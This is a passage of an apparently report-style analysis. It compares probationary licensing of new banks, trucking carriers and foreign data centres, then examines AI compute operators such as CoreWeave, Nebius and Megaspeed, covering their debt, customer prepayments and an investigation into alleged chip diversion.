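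The last column is only a rough guide to how selective the OCC was, because the OCC may decide on an application in a later year than it receives it. Many of the applications from 2025 and 2026 were probably still pending in August. But from 2000 to 2009 the OCC received 102 more applications than it approved, so a sizeable number of proposed national banks were never approved. Formal denials may account for few of these. For example, the OCC's *Key Data & Statistics* lists nine charter applications and no denials in the 2025 fiscal year. No one knows how many of the unapproved banks would have failed if they had opened.

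The recent surge will also be hard to compare with earlier ones. Lawson and Mangulabnan (2025) counted 31 applications for US bank charters of all kinds in 2025 up to 19 December, nearly four times the total for 2024. Trust banks and industrial loan companies (state-chartered lenders that commercial firms can own) led the increase.

Trust banks don't make traditional loans, as Banking Dive points out, so they shouldn't follow the pattern of loans going bad after a few years. Any failures will have other causes and may come at other ages. For the new banks that do lend, DeYoung's estimates suggest the worst years would be the early to mid-2030s.

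### What failed banks looked like beforehand

Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs of US government agencies, review individual bank failures to find out what examiners noticed and whether they acted in time, which averages can't show. The reviews can trace what examiners wrote and how managers responded. But they cover only failed banks, so they can't show how many other banks received the same warnings and recovered.

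Lee and Yom's figures allow a rougher post-mortem of the 133 failed banks as a group. These banks failed at an average age of 29 quarters, or a little over seven years. Lee and Yom compared their accounts over the previous five years with those of young banks that survived or merged:

| Time before failure | Approximate age | Median condition of the failed banks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years | Higher earnings than the banks that survived or merged |
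| 3 years | 4 years | Capital and earnings starting to fall, bad loans starting to rise |
| Final quarters | 7 years | Capital close to zero, losses of up to 6 percent of assets |

The banks that later failed were the most profitable of the three groups at about two years old, midway through a normal probation. Their accounts began to deteriorate about a year after a three-year probation would have ended. The ages are averages, and most of these banks failed from 2009 to 2011, so the timing also reflects the collapse of the property market. Even so, a regulator that judged these banks by their early profits would have worried least about the ones that later failed.

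That result also qualifies DeYoung's finding that higher first-year profits made survival more likely. Early profits can come from good management or from risky loans that haven't gone bad yet, so an examiner has to identify their source.

Examiners eventually recognised the danger. They rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and all 133 failed banks had a final rating of 5. By contrast, 60.5 percent of the young banks that other banks acquired had a final rating of 1 or 2. The rest, up to 77 banks, may have been in some difficulty when they found a buyer, so the failure rate of 12.8 percent probably understates how many young banks got into trouble.

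A final rating doesn't show when examiners first became worried or how firmly they acted. DeYoung cites a 1996 study by Hunter, Verbrugge and Whidbee, which found that among new savings and loan associations that eventually failed, those with many bad assets or rapid growth stayed open longer. Hunter and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that regulators had let them carry on, in which case better detection alone wouldn't have been enough.

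There is less evidence on departures from approved plans. The FDIC reported such departures among troubled young banks, and added in its 2016 article that these banks lacked adequate controls for the extra risk. But it doesn't say how many banks departed from their plans, or whether they had asked for approval first. Without similar figures for the survivors, it is also unclear whether failed banks changed their plans more often. Some survivors may have succeeded because they dropped a bad plan.

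The survival studies, the FDIC's reasons for its rule change and the accounts of failed banks all point to trouble after the third year. This supports a longer probation, but also a different kind of examination during the first three years. Early on, the failed banks' heavy construction lending and unstable funding were easier to see than their losses. An examiner who asked what would happen to a two-year-old bank if house prices fell could have found weaknesses even at a bank with excellent profits.

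## Probationary licences in other industries

Probation for an American bank ends mainly because enough time has passed, whereas Britain and Australia let new banks start on a restricted licence until they can show they are ready. US trucking has tens of thousands of new firms a year, so the results of probation there are easier to measure than those for a handful of new banks. The US Commerce Department's scheme for vetting foreign data centres that want American AI chips may be the closest precedent for licensing compute operators.

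### Trucking: eighteen months and an audit

A company that wants to carry goods or passengers across US state lines must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). Registration requires no exam or business plan review. The main check comes later, under rules in the eCFR's *Safety Fitness Procedures*. For 18 months, officials monitor the new carrier's record in roadside inspections, though it can add as many trucks as it likes during that time. An auditor also examines its paperwork, usually after at least three months of operation. Freight carriers must have this audit within 12 months and passenger carriers within 120 days.

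The auditor looks at drivers' qualifications and working hours, vehicle maintenance, accident records, and drug and alcohol testing. A carrier automatically fails for any of 16 violations, such as using a driver it knows has tested positive for drugs. It then has 60 days to correct the problem, or 45 if it carries passengers or hazardous materials. If it doesn't, FMCSA revokes its registration. The carrier can apply again after 30 days and start a new 18-month period.

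A new motor carrier that passes its safety audit gets permanent registration at the end of the 18-month monitoring period. If the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration hasn't audited the carrier by then, it remains a new entrant until the agency does.

The 16 violations come from FMCSA's *New Entrant Safety Assurance Process* (2008), a rule the agency wrote after hearing that carriers without basic safety controls were passing the audit. It also abolished a form on which applicants certified that they knew the safety regulations, because many had certified this falsely.

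FMCSA's *The New Entrant Safety Review Report to Congress* (2017) gives the results for the following years:

| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for a registration number | 66,555 | 70,491 |
| Carriers that closed, moved to in-state work, missed the audit or lost contact | 30,785 | 37,285 |
| Audits | 34,478 | 28,857 |
| Audits failed | 32% | 18% |

About half of the applicants dropped out. Among the rest, the failure rate fell by almost half, but this could mean either that new carriers became safer or that they learned what auditors look for.

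Crashes are a better measure. In 2015, new carriers had 3.3 crashes per 100 vehicles and established carriers had 2.1. FMCSA can audit a new carrier early if it has at least three inspections in 90 days and inspectors order its drivers or vehicles off the road in at least half of them. New carriers with that record had 7.1 crashes per 100 vehicles. FMCSA asked Congress to let it choose which carriers to audit according to risk, but in June 2026 the rules still required an audit of every new carrier.

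Like new banks, new carriers remain riskier than established ones after their probation ends. Stowe (2024), in *New Entrant Training and Testing*, reported an FMCSA analysis of 174,247 carriers that completed the programme from 2015 to 2020. In the two years after completing it, they had 8.6 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 4.3 at established carriers of similar size. Their fatal crash rate was also almost twice as high.

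This comparison doesn't show whether the programme prevents crashes, because it doesn't include new carriers that faced no monitoring or audit. FMCSA predicted in 2008 that its stricter audits would prevent 39,929 crashes over ten years, but the prediction relied on a guess. Earlier research had found that a more thorough inspection, called a compliance review, cut a carrier's crash rate by 17.5 percent. FMCSA assumed that an audit would be half as effective. It applied the resulting 8.75 percent to new carriers' rate of 0.94 crashes per million miles:

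0.94 × 0.0875 ≈ 0.082 fewer crashes per million miles

It then multiplied this by the 9,577 carriers that would correct their faults and by 0.4 million miles each, to get about 315 crashes in the first year. Almost three-quarters of the ten-year total came from a separate estimate of the benefit of forcing out carriers that failed.

Even the 17.5 percent may be too high, because inspectors often review carriers after complaints or violations, and a carrier picked after a bad year would probably improve somewhat without a review.

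By 2017 FMCSA had seen no improvement in crashes among new carriers as a group, but their roadside inspection results did improve. In fiscal year 2014, inspectors took a driver off the road in 12.2 percent of inspections in a carrier's first month and 9.1 percent in its eighteenth, compared with 4.3 percent for established carriers. The rate for new carriers may have fallen only because the worst ones dropped out in between.

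But the audits may still be worthwhile. FMCSA calculated that the 2008 changes would cover their costs if they lowered new carriers' crash rate by just 1.3 percent, an effect that would be very hard to see in the averages. Each audit also costs only roughly $1,100, judging by the programme's 2016 budget of $32 million.

The programme later struggled to keep up with the number of new carriers. Registrations doubled from 8,500 a month in 2019 to 17,000 in 2021, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers*. Land Line's *Trucking groups want Congress, FMCSA to crack down on bad actors* (2026) reports a letter from two trade associations, which cited FMCSA data showing that audits covered less than a quarter of the carriers in the programme and that only 58.5 percent of those audits were on time. The associations represent existing truckers, who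 gain when fewer competitors enter, but the figures come from the regulator. A carrier loses nothing when its audit is late, since it operates on the same terms before and after.

Congress told the agency in 2012 to create a written exam for new carriers, but none exists yet. According to FreightWaves' *The Safety Audit Comes After the Trucks Are Already Rolling*, the agency planned to publish its next notice on the subject in November 2026.

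Some evidence suggests that preparing carriers early helps. In a Montana trial from 2010 to 2012, new carriers took a course in safety rules and business survival, and most also completed a practice audit. Carriers that completed the practice audit had 0.067 crashes per driver, 21 percent fewer than the 0.085 for other new carriers. Stowe's presentation gives the reduction as nearly 30 percent, apparently because FMCSA divided the difference by the smaller number. Only 3.3 percent of the trained carriers failed the real audit in 2013, compared with 17.1 percent of the others. But the practice audit was optional and the analysis left out carriers that skipped it, so the trained group may have been more careful to begin with.

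Some motor carriers escape a bad record by registering again under another name. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration calls them chameleon carriers. A bill described in FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026) would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain registration numbers immediately. Operators could evade any probation in the same way if it applied only to the company and not to the people behind it.

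### Britain: finishing the bank under a deposit cap

British regulators can license a bank before it is finished. The period that follows, called mobilisation, lasts up to 12 months, during which the bank may hold no more than £50,000 in total deposits. Regulators introduced mobilisation after a 2013 review of the barriers facing new banks. It is voluntary, but most new banks choose it, according to Griffin's *What does authorised with restrictions mean*, an account by a bank that completed the process in February 2024.

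The Bank of England says a licence helps a new bank raise money, hire staff and sign contracts with suppliers. The OCC's preliminary approval serves much the same purpose, but a British bank in mobilisation already has its licence and must meet the regulators' basic standards from the first day. It needs a complete business plan, enough capital for the mobilisation period, a chair, a chief executive and usually a finance chief. It can finish its computer systems, written policies and remaining hiring later.

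The regulators give each bank a list of work to complete. To have the cap removed, the bank must submit evidence, such as documents approved by its board, that it has done everything on the list. The regulators usually need at least three months to assess this evidence, so the bank has about nine months to do the work. If it misses the deadline or its work isn't good enough, they may take away its licence, though they make exceptions for delays beyond the bank's control. New banks often underestimate how long they will need, especially for building and testing computer systems.

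The cap on deposits is so low that a bank's failure during mobilisation would hurt few depositors, but it also means regulators learn little about how the bank copes with large numbers of customers. The cap applies only to deposits, so a bank can start lending its investors' money. Recognise Bank, for example, began making commercial loans at the end of 2020, before the regulators lifted its cap, according to MoneyAge's *Recognise Bank confirms removal of deposit restrictions by PRA*.

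A test based on submitted evidence also depends on honest applicants. One bank had too little capital when it left mobilisation. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, found in its enforcement notice that the bank had failed to report the shortfall and had repeatedly misled the regulator about its capital.

The PRA also supervises banks more closely after mobilisation. It generally classes a bank as "growing" from one to five years after the restrictions end, because many banks of that age expand quickly, lose money and need regular injections of capital. This stage covers much of the period when young American banks tended to fail. The PRA's *Non-systemic UK banks* sets out what it expects of growing banks' management, capital and plans for closing down. But Britain has too few new banks to show whether the closer supervision helps.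 The PRA authorised only 22 between 2013 and about 2020, according to Forvis Mazars' *PRA's approach to supervision of new and growing banks*.

### Australia: Xinja and Volt

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) launched a restricted licence in 2018 to increase competition in banking. The holder could take limited deposits for up to two years while it prepared for a full licence. After that it had to qualify or leave the industry, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA establishes new restricted ADI licensing framework*.

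Volt Bank received the first restricted licence in May 2018 and a full one only eight months later (Santoreneos, 2019, *APRA grants Volt Bank ADI licence*). A second start-up, Xinja, received its restricted licence in December 2018 and later a full one.

Xinja had returned all its deposits by January 2021, and APRA confirmed the next month that it had revoked the bank's licence. Volt was still testing its savings account in August 2021, more than two and a half years after it got its full licence, according to *Regulator makes it harder to become a bank in post-Xinja world*. In June 2022, Volt announced that it would return its customers' deposits. It finished in July, and APRA revoked its licence that September (FX News Group's *APRA extends IN1Bank's licence to operate as restricted ADI*).

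The two banks that closed had already met the standard for a full licence, though the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2022) presents them as restricted banks that missed it and had to leave banking. Their closures are better evidence that the test for leaving probation was too easy.

APRA reached a similar view. In announcing its proposed changes, APRA (2021) said that its review had found a need to focus more on whether new banks could last and less on the short-term goal of getting a licence. It made three main changes that August:

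- Before it can get a full licence, a restricted bank must have launched, on a limited scale, both a deposit account and a product that earns income, such as a loan.
- APRA gives new banks clearer capital requirements for each stage of their growth.
- New banks need a more advanced plan for financial trouble, including a way to close while they can still pay everyone.

The first change makes it harder for a bank to pass the test with plans alone. A bank that only takes deposits pays interest without earning any from borrowers, so regulators can't tell whether its business works. The new rule would probably have delayed Volt's full licence, because Volt took so long to finish its savings account. APRA expected the higher standard to reduce applications, according to *Why it could be harder for neobanks to launch in Australia*.

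The two-year limit has proved flexible. In mid-2021, APRA gave more time to IN1Bank, then the only bank with a restricted licence, because of COVID-19 and its own change of approach as regulator (FX News Group's *APRA extends IN1Bank’s licence as restricted ADI*). APRA granted a second extension in 2022 and said each time that the decision set no precedent.

Xinja and Volt returned their customers' deposits when they closed, so the direct damage to the public was small. Regulators can tolerate some bad approvals if the firms can close without losing customers' money, and APRA now asks new banks to plan for such a closure.

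### Foreign data centres that want American chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced AI chips. Its Validated End User programme lets approved foreign companies receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each export. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centres.

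A data centre operator may have to give BIS detailed information about its customers, security measures and compliance procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country's government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe. A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments and other agencies reviews each application. When it announced the programme, the Commerce Department said operators must commit to extensive physical and digital security and new reporting requirements. They must also accept on-site reviews by US officials.

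These conditions deal with misuse and theft, and they involve looking at an operator's customers as well as the operator itself.

However, operators don't need the programme to do business. It gives them a faster route to chips, but under BIS's export regulations, an operator that BIS turns down can still get ordinary export licences. The programme also covers only data centres outside the United States, so it places no conditions on domestic clusters.

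In January 2025, the AI diffusion rule, a broad set of controls on AI chip exports, added two new versions of the authorization. One, the National Validated End User, was for operators that own their computing capacity, according to *New BIS License Types C76*. The guidelines require a "credible plan to meet or demonstrated track record of meeting" security standards for large data centres, according to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. A new firm without a track record could therefore apply with a plan, much as a bank's founders do.

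The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still included the guidelines in late August 2026, but that doesn't mean BIS applies them. The original data centre authorization predates the diffusion rule and could still be in force. It is unclear whether BIS has approved any data centre operator under either version, or what has replaced the withdrawn rule. The programme shows what a government has been willing to ask of compute operators, but there are no results to compare with the trucking and banking figures.

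### Time, tests and size

The schemes end their restrictions in different ways:

| Scheme | Time limit | Test for full permission | Limit on size before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US banks | Normally at least three years | No fixed test | Capital ratio |
| US trucking | At least 18 months | One audit | None |
| UK mobilisation | Normally at most 12 months | Evidence of completed work | £50,000 in total deposits |
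| Australia's restricted licence | Normally at most two years | Limited launch of two products, since 2021 | Caps on deposits |

The data centre programme isn't in the table because it has no obvious probationary stage. The operator accepts the security and reporting conditions as part of its approval.

A minimum period stops a regulator from ending a firm's probation after one good inspection, but the firm may still be risky when the period ends. The trucking figures show this remaining risk on a much larger scale than the bank studies do. A maximum period stops an unfinished firm from holding a probationary licence indefinitely, but it also encourages the firm to put getting a full licence ahead of building its business. Australia's experience suggests that passing a test quickly is weak evidence that a firm will last.

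What the regulator tests seems to matter more than how long it waits. Trucking auditors look mainly at records, and British regulators look mainly at evidence of preparation. APRA's newer test requires a bank to do some business with real customers, so it should reveal more. But a limited launch can't show how a bank will cope when it is a hundred times bigger.

None of these schemes lifts restrictions in stages as a firm proves itself at each size. In Britain, the deposit cap stays at £50,000 until the regulators remove it, after which the bank's capital is the main limit. The bank's fastest growth can therefore start just as its formal restrictions end. Raising the cap in steps, with an inspection at each step, would make that growth more gradual.

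One feature of the data centre programme could work similarly. BIS approves each data centre by name and location, so an operator would presumably need a new approval to use the programme at another site. The operator could still expand a great deal at an approved site, unless the approval also limited the number of chips there.

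## What is known about neoclouds and new cluster builders

No regulator appears to license compute operators, so none has records of how they turned out. The evidence comes from company results, business registries, export investigations and news reports, and most of it concerns a few large firms. There are hundreds of neoclouds, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*.

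The four operators below differ widely in background and finances. They don't publish the same figures either, so the table has to use different measures of size:

| Operator | Background | Size | Known borrowing | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | US neocloud founded in 2017 | Over 1.7 gigawatts of active power | About $47 billion | Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI |
| Nebius | Neocloud backed by the chipmaker Nvidia | About a gigawatt planned | Includes a $3.5 billion loan from Citi | Microsoft, Meta |
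| SpaceX | Elon Musk's rocket and AI company | $7.6 billion in AI revenue in one quarter | Includes $40 billion for Nvidia chips | Anthropic, Google |
| Megaspeed | Singapore firm, once a dormant gaming subsidiary | $3 billion in assets in 2024 | Includes a loan from Alibaba subsidiaries | Alibaba |

CoreWeave mined cryptocurrency before it moved into cloud computing in 2019, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. Its co-founder Michael Intrator still runs it. It has depended heavily on Microsoft, which accounted for 35 percent of revenue in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 67 percent in 2025, according to the part of CoreWeave's annual report reproduced in the online collection *Primary documents*. Its newer contracts are spread across more customers. Meta has committed $35 billion through 2032 and OpenAI about $22 billion. By late 2025 no customer accounted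 for more than 35 percent of CoreWeave's contracted but undelivered work, down from 85 percent at the start of that year, according to Alpha Spread.

Nebius, led by Arkady Volozh, is expanding mainly to serve Microsoft and Meta. Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened* reports that the company has $40 billion in long-term customer contracts, which it could use as collateral. Its loan from Citi lasts only about a year, so Nebius will soon have to repay or refinance it.

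SpaceX runs its own data centres and rents out capacity. Most of its AI revenue in a recent quarter came from renting computing power to Anthropic, Google and others, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. A company that builds clusters for its own AI can therefore also rent them to its competitors. SpaceX has income from other businesses too, which makes borrowing easier.

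### How fast they build

Operators often describe their size by the electricity their sites can draw. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. CoreWeave reports its active power, which is already in service, and its contracted power, which also includes sites that aren't ready yet. These figures come from CoreWeave (2026), CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) and Business Wire (2025):

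| CoreWeave | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active power (megawatts) | About 590 | Over 1,700 |
| Contracted power (megawatts) | 2,900 | Over 4,600 |
| Revenue in the quarter ($ million) | 1,365 | 3,661 |
| Contracted future revenue ($ billion) | 55.6 | 132.5 |

CoreWeave's active power grew by about 190 percent in a year, doubling roughly every eight months. The median new bank in Lee and Yom's study grew about as fast in its first year, but it started with almost nothing, while CoreWeave was about nine years old and already had hundreds of megawatts running.

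A three-year probation starting at CoreWeave's founding in 2017 would have ended in 2020, soon after the company switched from crypto to cloud computing, and would have missed this growth. A bank that changed its business so completely would have needed its regulator's consent, but CoreWeave's founders only had to convince their investors and lenders.

CoreWeave's results allow a rough estimate of how long the company as a whole takes to bring contracted power into service. In September 2025 it had about 2.3 gigawatts under contract that weren't yet active, and over the next year it switched on about 1.1 gigawatts. At that pace, the original 2.3 gigawatts would take about two years. This fits what managers said at the time, that more than a gigawatt of unsold capacity would mostly come online within 12 to 24 months. The results give total power but no construction dates, so we can't tell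 from them how long a single site takes to build.

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects data centres outside China to add 51 gigawatts in 2027, about double the figure for 2026. Builders had already started three-quarters of those projects by late 2026. If the forecast is right, they will have to take the remaining quarter from ground-breaking to operation in little more than a year.

A lack of electricity or finished buildings can delay an operator that has plenty of chips. Amazon has stored billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in warehouses because it can't get enough power, according to Business Insider's sources. CoreWeave fell behind in late 2025 because an outside company was slow to finish the buildings that would house CoreWeave's computers. Microsoft pulled out of a deal with Nscale, an English neocloud, for a British data centre after a lack of power delayed the site. A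 reviewer could have spotted the risk at the Nscale site early by asking whether it had a firm grid connection. Delays also put an operator's revenue at risk. For example, CoreWeave's $132.5 billion in future revenue depends on delivering the capacity it promised.

### Debt and the October sell-off

In October 2026, investors began to doubt that neoclouds could repay their debts. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 fell below 80 cents on the dollar, a level investors often take as a sign of financial strain. Yields on some of its bonds reached 15 percent. The price of its credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, implied a 60 percent chance of default. Investors' actual estimate was probably lower, since sellers also charge for taking on the risk.

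CoreWeave's accounts show why there is concern. In the third quarter of 2026, it paid $846 million in net interest, four times its operating income of $207 million, as Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) points out. A year earlier, interest was about six times operating income, so the relative burden has fallen, even though the quarterly loss grew from $110 million to $709 million.

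The company can look healthy or sick depending on which line of its results one reads:

| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Share of revenue | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA | 62% | Leaves out interest, the falling value of equipment and some other costs |
| Operating income | 6% | Counts the falling value of equipment but not interest |
| Net result | –19% | Counts both |

Newer chips keep replacing older ones, so the falling value of equipment matters a great deal to a business that owns expensive chips. In November, though, CoreWeave reported that rental prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips had risen 30 to 50 percent since the previous quarter. It also raised its revenue forecast for the year to at least $13 billion. But it plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on construction and equipment in 2026, almost three times its forecast revenue, and its executives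 don't expect an adjusted profit until the first half of 2028.

Other neoclouds had trouble raising money too. Volozh said some sources of debt were temporarily unavailable, though he thought Nebius had enough money to build its planned gigawatt of capacity. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, abandoned its stock market listing after investors questioned its $30 billion valuation. Shares in Elice, a South Korean neocloud, fell more than 30 percent after their debut.

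The research firm Gartner expects more than 80 percent of neoclouds to stop operating independently by the end of the decade. That figure includes firms bought by competitors, and a sale can be an orderly exit. In DeYoung's study, other banks bought 46 percent of the new banks, twice the share that failed. Elon Musk warned that more than 200 AI infrastructure companies could run into severe difficulty, according to Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall as Elon Musk warns*. His company SpaceX competes with them for customers and loans, so he has an interest in giving that warning.

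None of these warning signs were visible when CoreWeave was founded in 2017. It was a small crypto company then, and it took on most of its debt later, along with its chips and data centres. An examiner at the time would have had no reason to ask about Microsoft's share of its revenue or the rental price of old AI chips. A regulator could only have found these signs by checking again as the company grew.

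### Customers who pay in advance

CoreWeave expects to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers in the three months after its November results. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that prepayments and partners such as Nvidia should fund most of the company's spending in 2027. Nebius is also using customer prepayments. This money is cheaper than a bond at 15 percent, but it moves some of the risk from lenders to customers. A customer that has paid for computing power it hasn't yet received could lose money if the operator fails, much as an uninsured depositor could if a bank fails.

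The bankruptcy of Poolin, a bitcoin mining company, shows how much customers can lose when a computing operator fails. Poolin isn't an AI cloud, but it also owned sites full of specialised computers that use a lot of power. It froze customers' balances in 2022 and filed for bankruptcy in July 2026, according to *Poolin files Chapter 11, seeks $52M sale amid $163.7M IOUs* (2026). It owed about 11,700 customers $163.7 million, and the opening bid for its two Texas sites was $52 million. Even if all of that went to the customers, they would recover less than a third of what they were owed. The sites may keep running under a new owner.

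A large AI company can protect itself better than Poolin's customers could, because it can read an operator's accounts, negotiate for collateral and spread its work over several operators. Smaller customers may have to accept whatever contract an operator offers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the best-documented case of an operator that authorities suspect of diverting chips to buyers whom US export rules exclude. It began in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and took its present name in March 2023. Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations* describes business filings that put its assets at $33 million in 2023 and $3 billion in 2024. Its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. In 2024 it committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips within a year, according to a New York Times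 investigation summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation that same year after noticing suspicious activity. According to a joint account by the Commerce and Justice Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean law enforcement inspected the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

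On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them US-controlled goods, and officials will deny applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but didn't claim that diversion had been proved.

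At the start of December 2026 the evidence stood as follows:

| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| Has anyone charged Megaspeed with a crime? | Apparently not. The US criminal investigation is open, and so is a separate police investigation in Singapore. |
| Did it send chips to China? | US authorities suspect it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no official finding is public. |
| Did Chinese companies use its chips remotely? | Alibaba was reportedly its largest customer, but it isn't known who used the computing power. |
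| Did its chips leave Malaysia? | Malaysia is investigating. Its prime minister says there is no evidence that they did. |

Reports differ on whether charges will follow. RedState's *Nvidia, Employees Subpoenaed in DOJ Probes Into Illegal AI Chip Exports* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Justice Department will probably charge people tied to Megaspeed soon. RedState is a partisan site, but it attributes this claim to CNN's sources in the department. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* notes that such investigations can end without charges.

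Reuters obtained records of 110 contracts, totaling about $13.3 billion, that Megaspeed approved internally in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that the total includes deposits, loans and about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so it isn't a measure of sales. The records don't show any hardware reaching China, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, which reproduces much of the Reuters report.

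Two of the largest entries involve Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that is now also on the Entity List. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit may have covered close to the full price of the machines. If so, the customer was paying for most of the operator's equipment. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

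This arrangement could have been legal. Until recently, US rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but didn't fully cover Chinese companies that rented the same chips in other countries. Investigators therefore have to establish where the machines went as well as who paid for them.

Some warning signs were visible before Megaspeed bought many chips. It had no revenue in 2023 and no obvious record in computing, and its $2 billion commitment was about 60 times its assets at the end of that year. The OCC asked bunq several times where $50 million was coming from, and a similar question to Megaspeed would probably have led officials to Alibaba. They would then have known whom to watch, though they wouldn't have had proof of any intention to break the law.

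Establishing who was in charge would have been harder, because an official who relied on the registry would have missed the person apparently running the company. Filings show that Alice Huang was managing director for eight months and left that post in November 2023. They list only two officers, the director Tan Yong Pong and a company secretary. But the US agents who visited in June 2025 interviewed Huang as chief executive, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

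### Other smuggling cases

In Singapore, prosecutors have charged five people and six companies in a separate case. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that two of the companies bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to crime. The courts haven't ruled on the charges.

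In March 2026, US prosecutors charged two executives and a contractor of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations under the current administration. Some of the alleged smuggling took place at suppliers and resellers, before the chips reached any cluster, so licensing only cluster operators wouldn't have covered it.

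### The security record

Much less is publicly known about break-ins and misuse at neoclouds than about their debts. Listed companies must publish their losses, but their quarterly results needn't include the outcome of security tests. In its results, CoreWeave announces work for defence and intelligence agencies, and a cloud system for biological research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Such customers presumably check an operator's defences before they sign, but they have good reason to keep their findings private.

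The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that neoclouds are secure. It is also unclear whether a firm's security problems would have been visible before it opened. Problems such as a missing security chief or an untested system could have been, but others arise when an operator adds sites, staff and customers faster than it can check them.

CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading developers of large AI models are its customers, so one weakness there might expose several of them to a serious breach at once.

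### Who already checks these firms

Lenders mainly assess whether they will be repaid. CoreWeave has borrowed against its customer contracts and against the chips themselves. A long contract with a rich customer such as Microsoft is good collateral, so lenders study who the customers are and how long they have committed to pay. In 2026, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan, its first designed for shorter contracts. Repayment of such a loan depends more on whether CoreWeave can find another customer when the first one leaves.

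When lenders became nervous in October, weaker firms struggled to borrow, which slowed their growth without a regulator's involvement. But lenders also supplied the tens of billions that CoreWeave owes, and they became cautious only after it had grown enormously. They also have little reason to care whether a neocloud's customer uses the chips for cyberattacks, as long as the customer pays.

Large customers check whether an operator can deliver working machines on time, and Microsoft's withdrawal from the Nscale site suggests that they will leave an operator that can't. They can also consult SemiAnalysis, which rates AI clouds and has given CoreWeave its top rating three times in a row. A customer worried about its own secrets has reason to examine an operator's security, but much less reason to ask who the operator's other customers are.

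Nvidia probably has the most power over neoclouds because it decides who gets its chips. It has supported them with easier credit, help in choosing sites and $20 billion in leases, according to The Information. It has invested in CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Firmus, and has agreed to buy, through April 2032, any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. These arrangements give Nvidia an unusually close view of the firms' finances, but they also mean it loses money if it cuts the firms off.

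Megaspeed shows both the strength and the weakness of this kind of control. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, more than 16 months before Commerce put it on the Entity List. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that a supplier can do this without a hearing or a public notice. But Nvidia acted only after Commerce had asked for its records, and by then Megaspeed had bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia since March 2023, according to trade records cited in Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

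In December 2025, Nvidia said publicly that its internal review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed six months earlier. Both could be reasonable, since a supplier may cut off a customer as a precaution, but anyone who relied on Nvidia's statement would have been misled about how much it trusted Megaspeed.

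Another reason to doubt that Nvidia could judge this customer impartially is that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, according to The Straits Times. He resigned on 12 November 2026. On 17 November, the board announced a committee to oversee export compliance, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The board reinstated him on 23 November. He then told Congress that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. The Justice Department is treating the company as a witness.

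### What outsiders can't see

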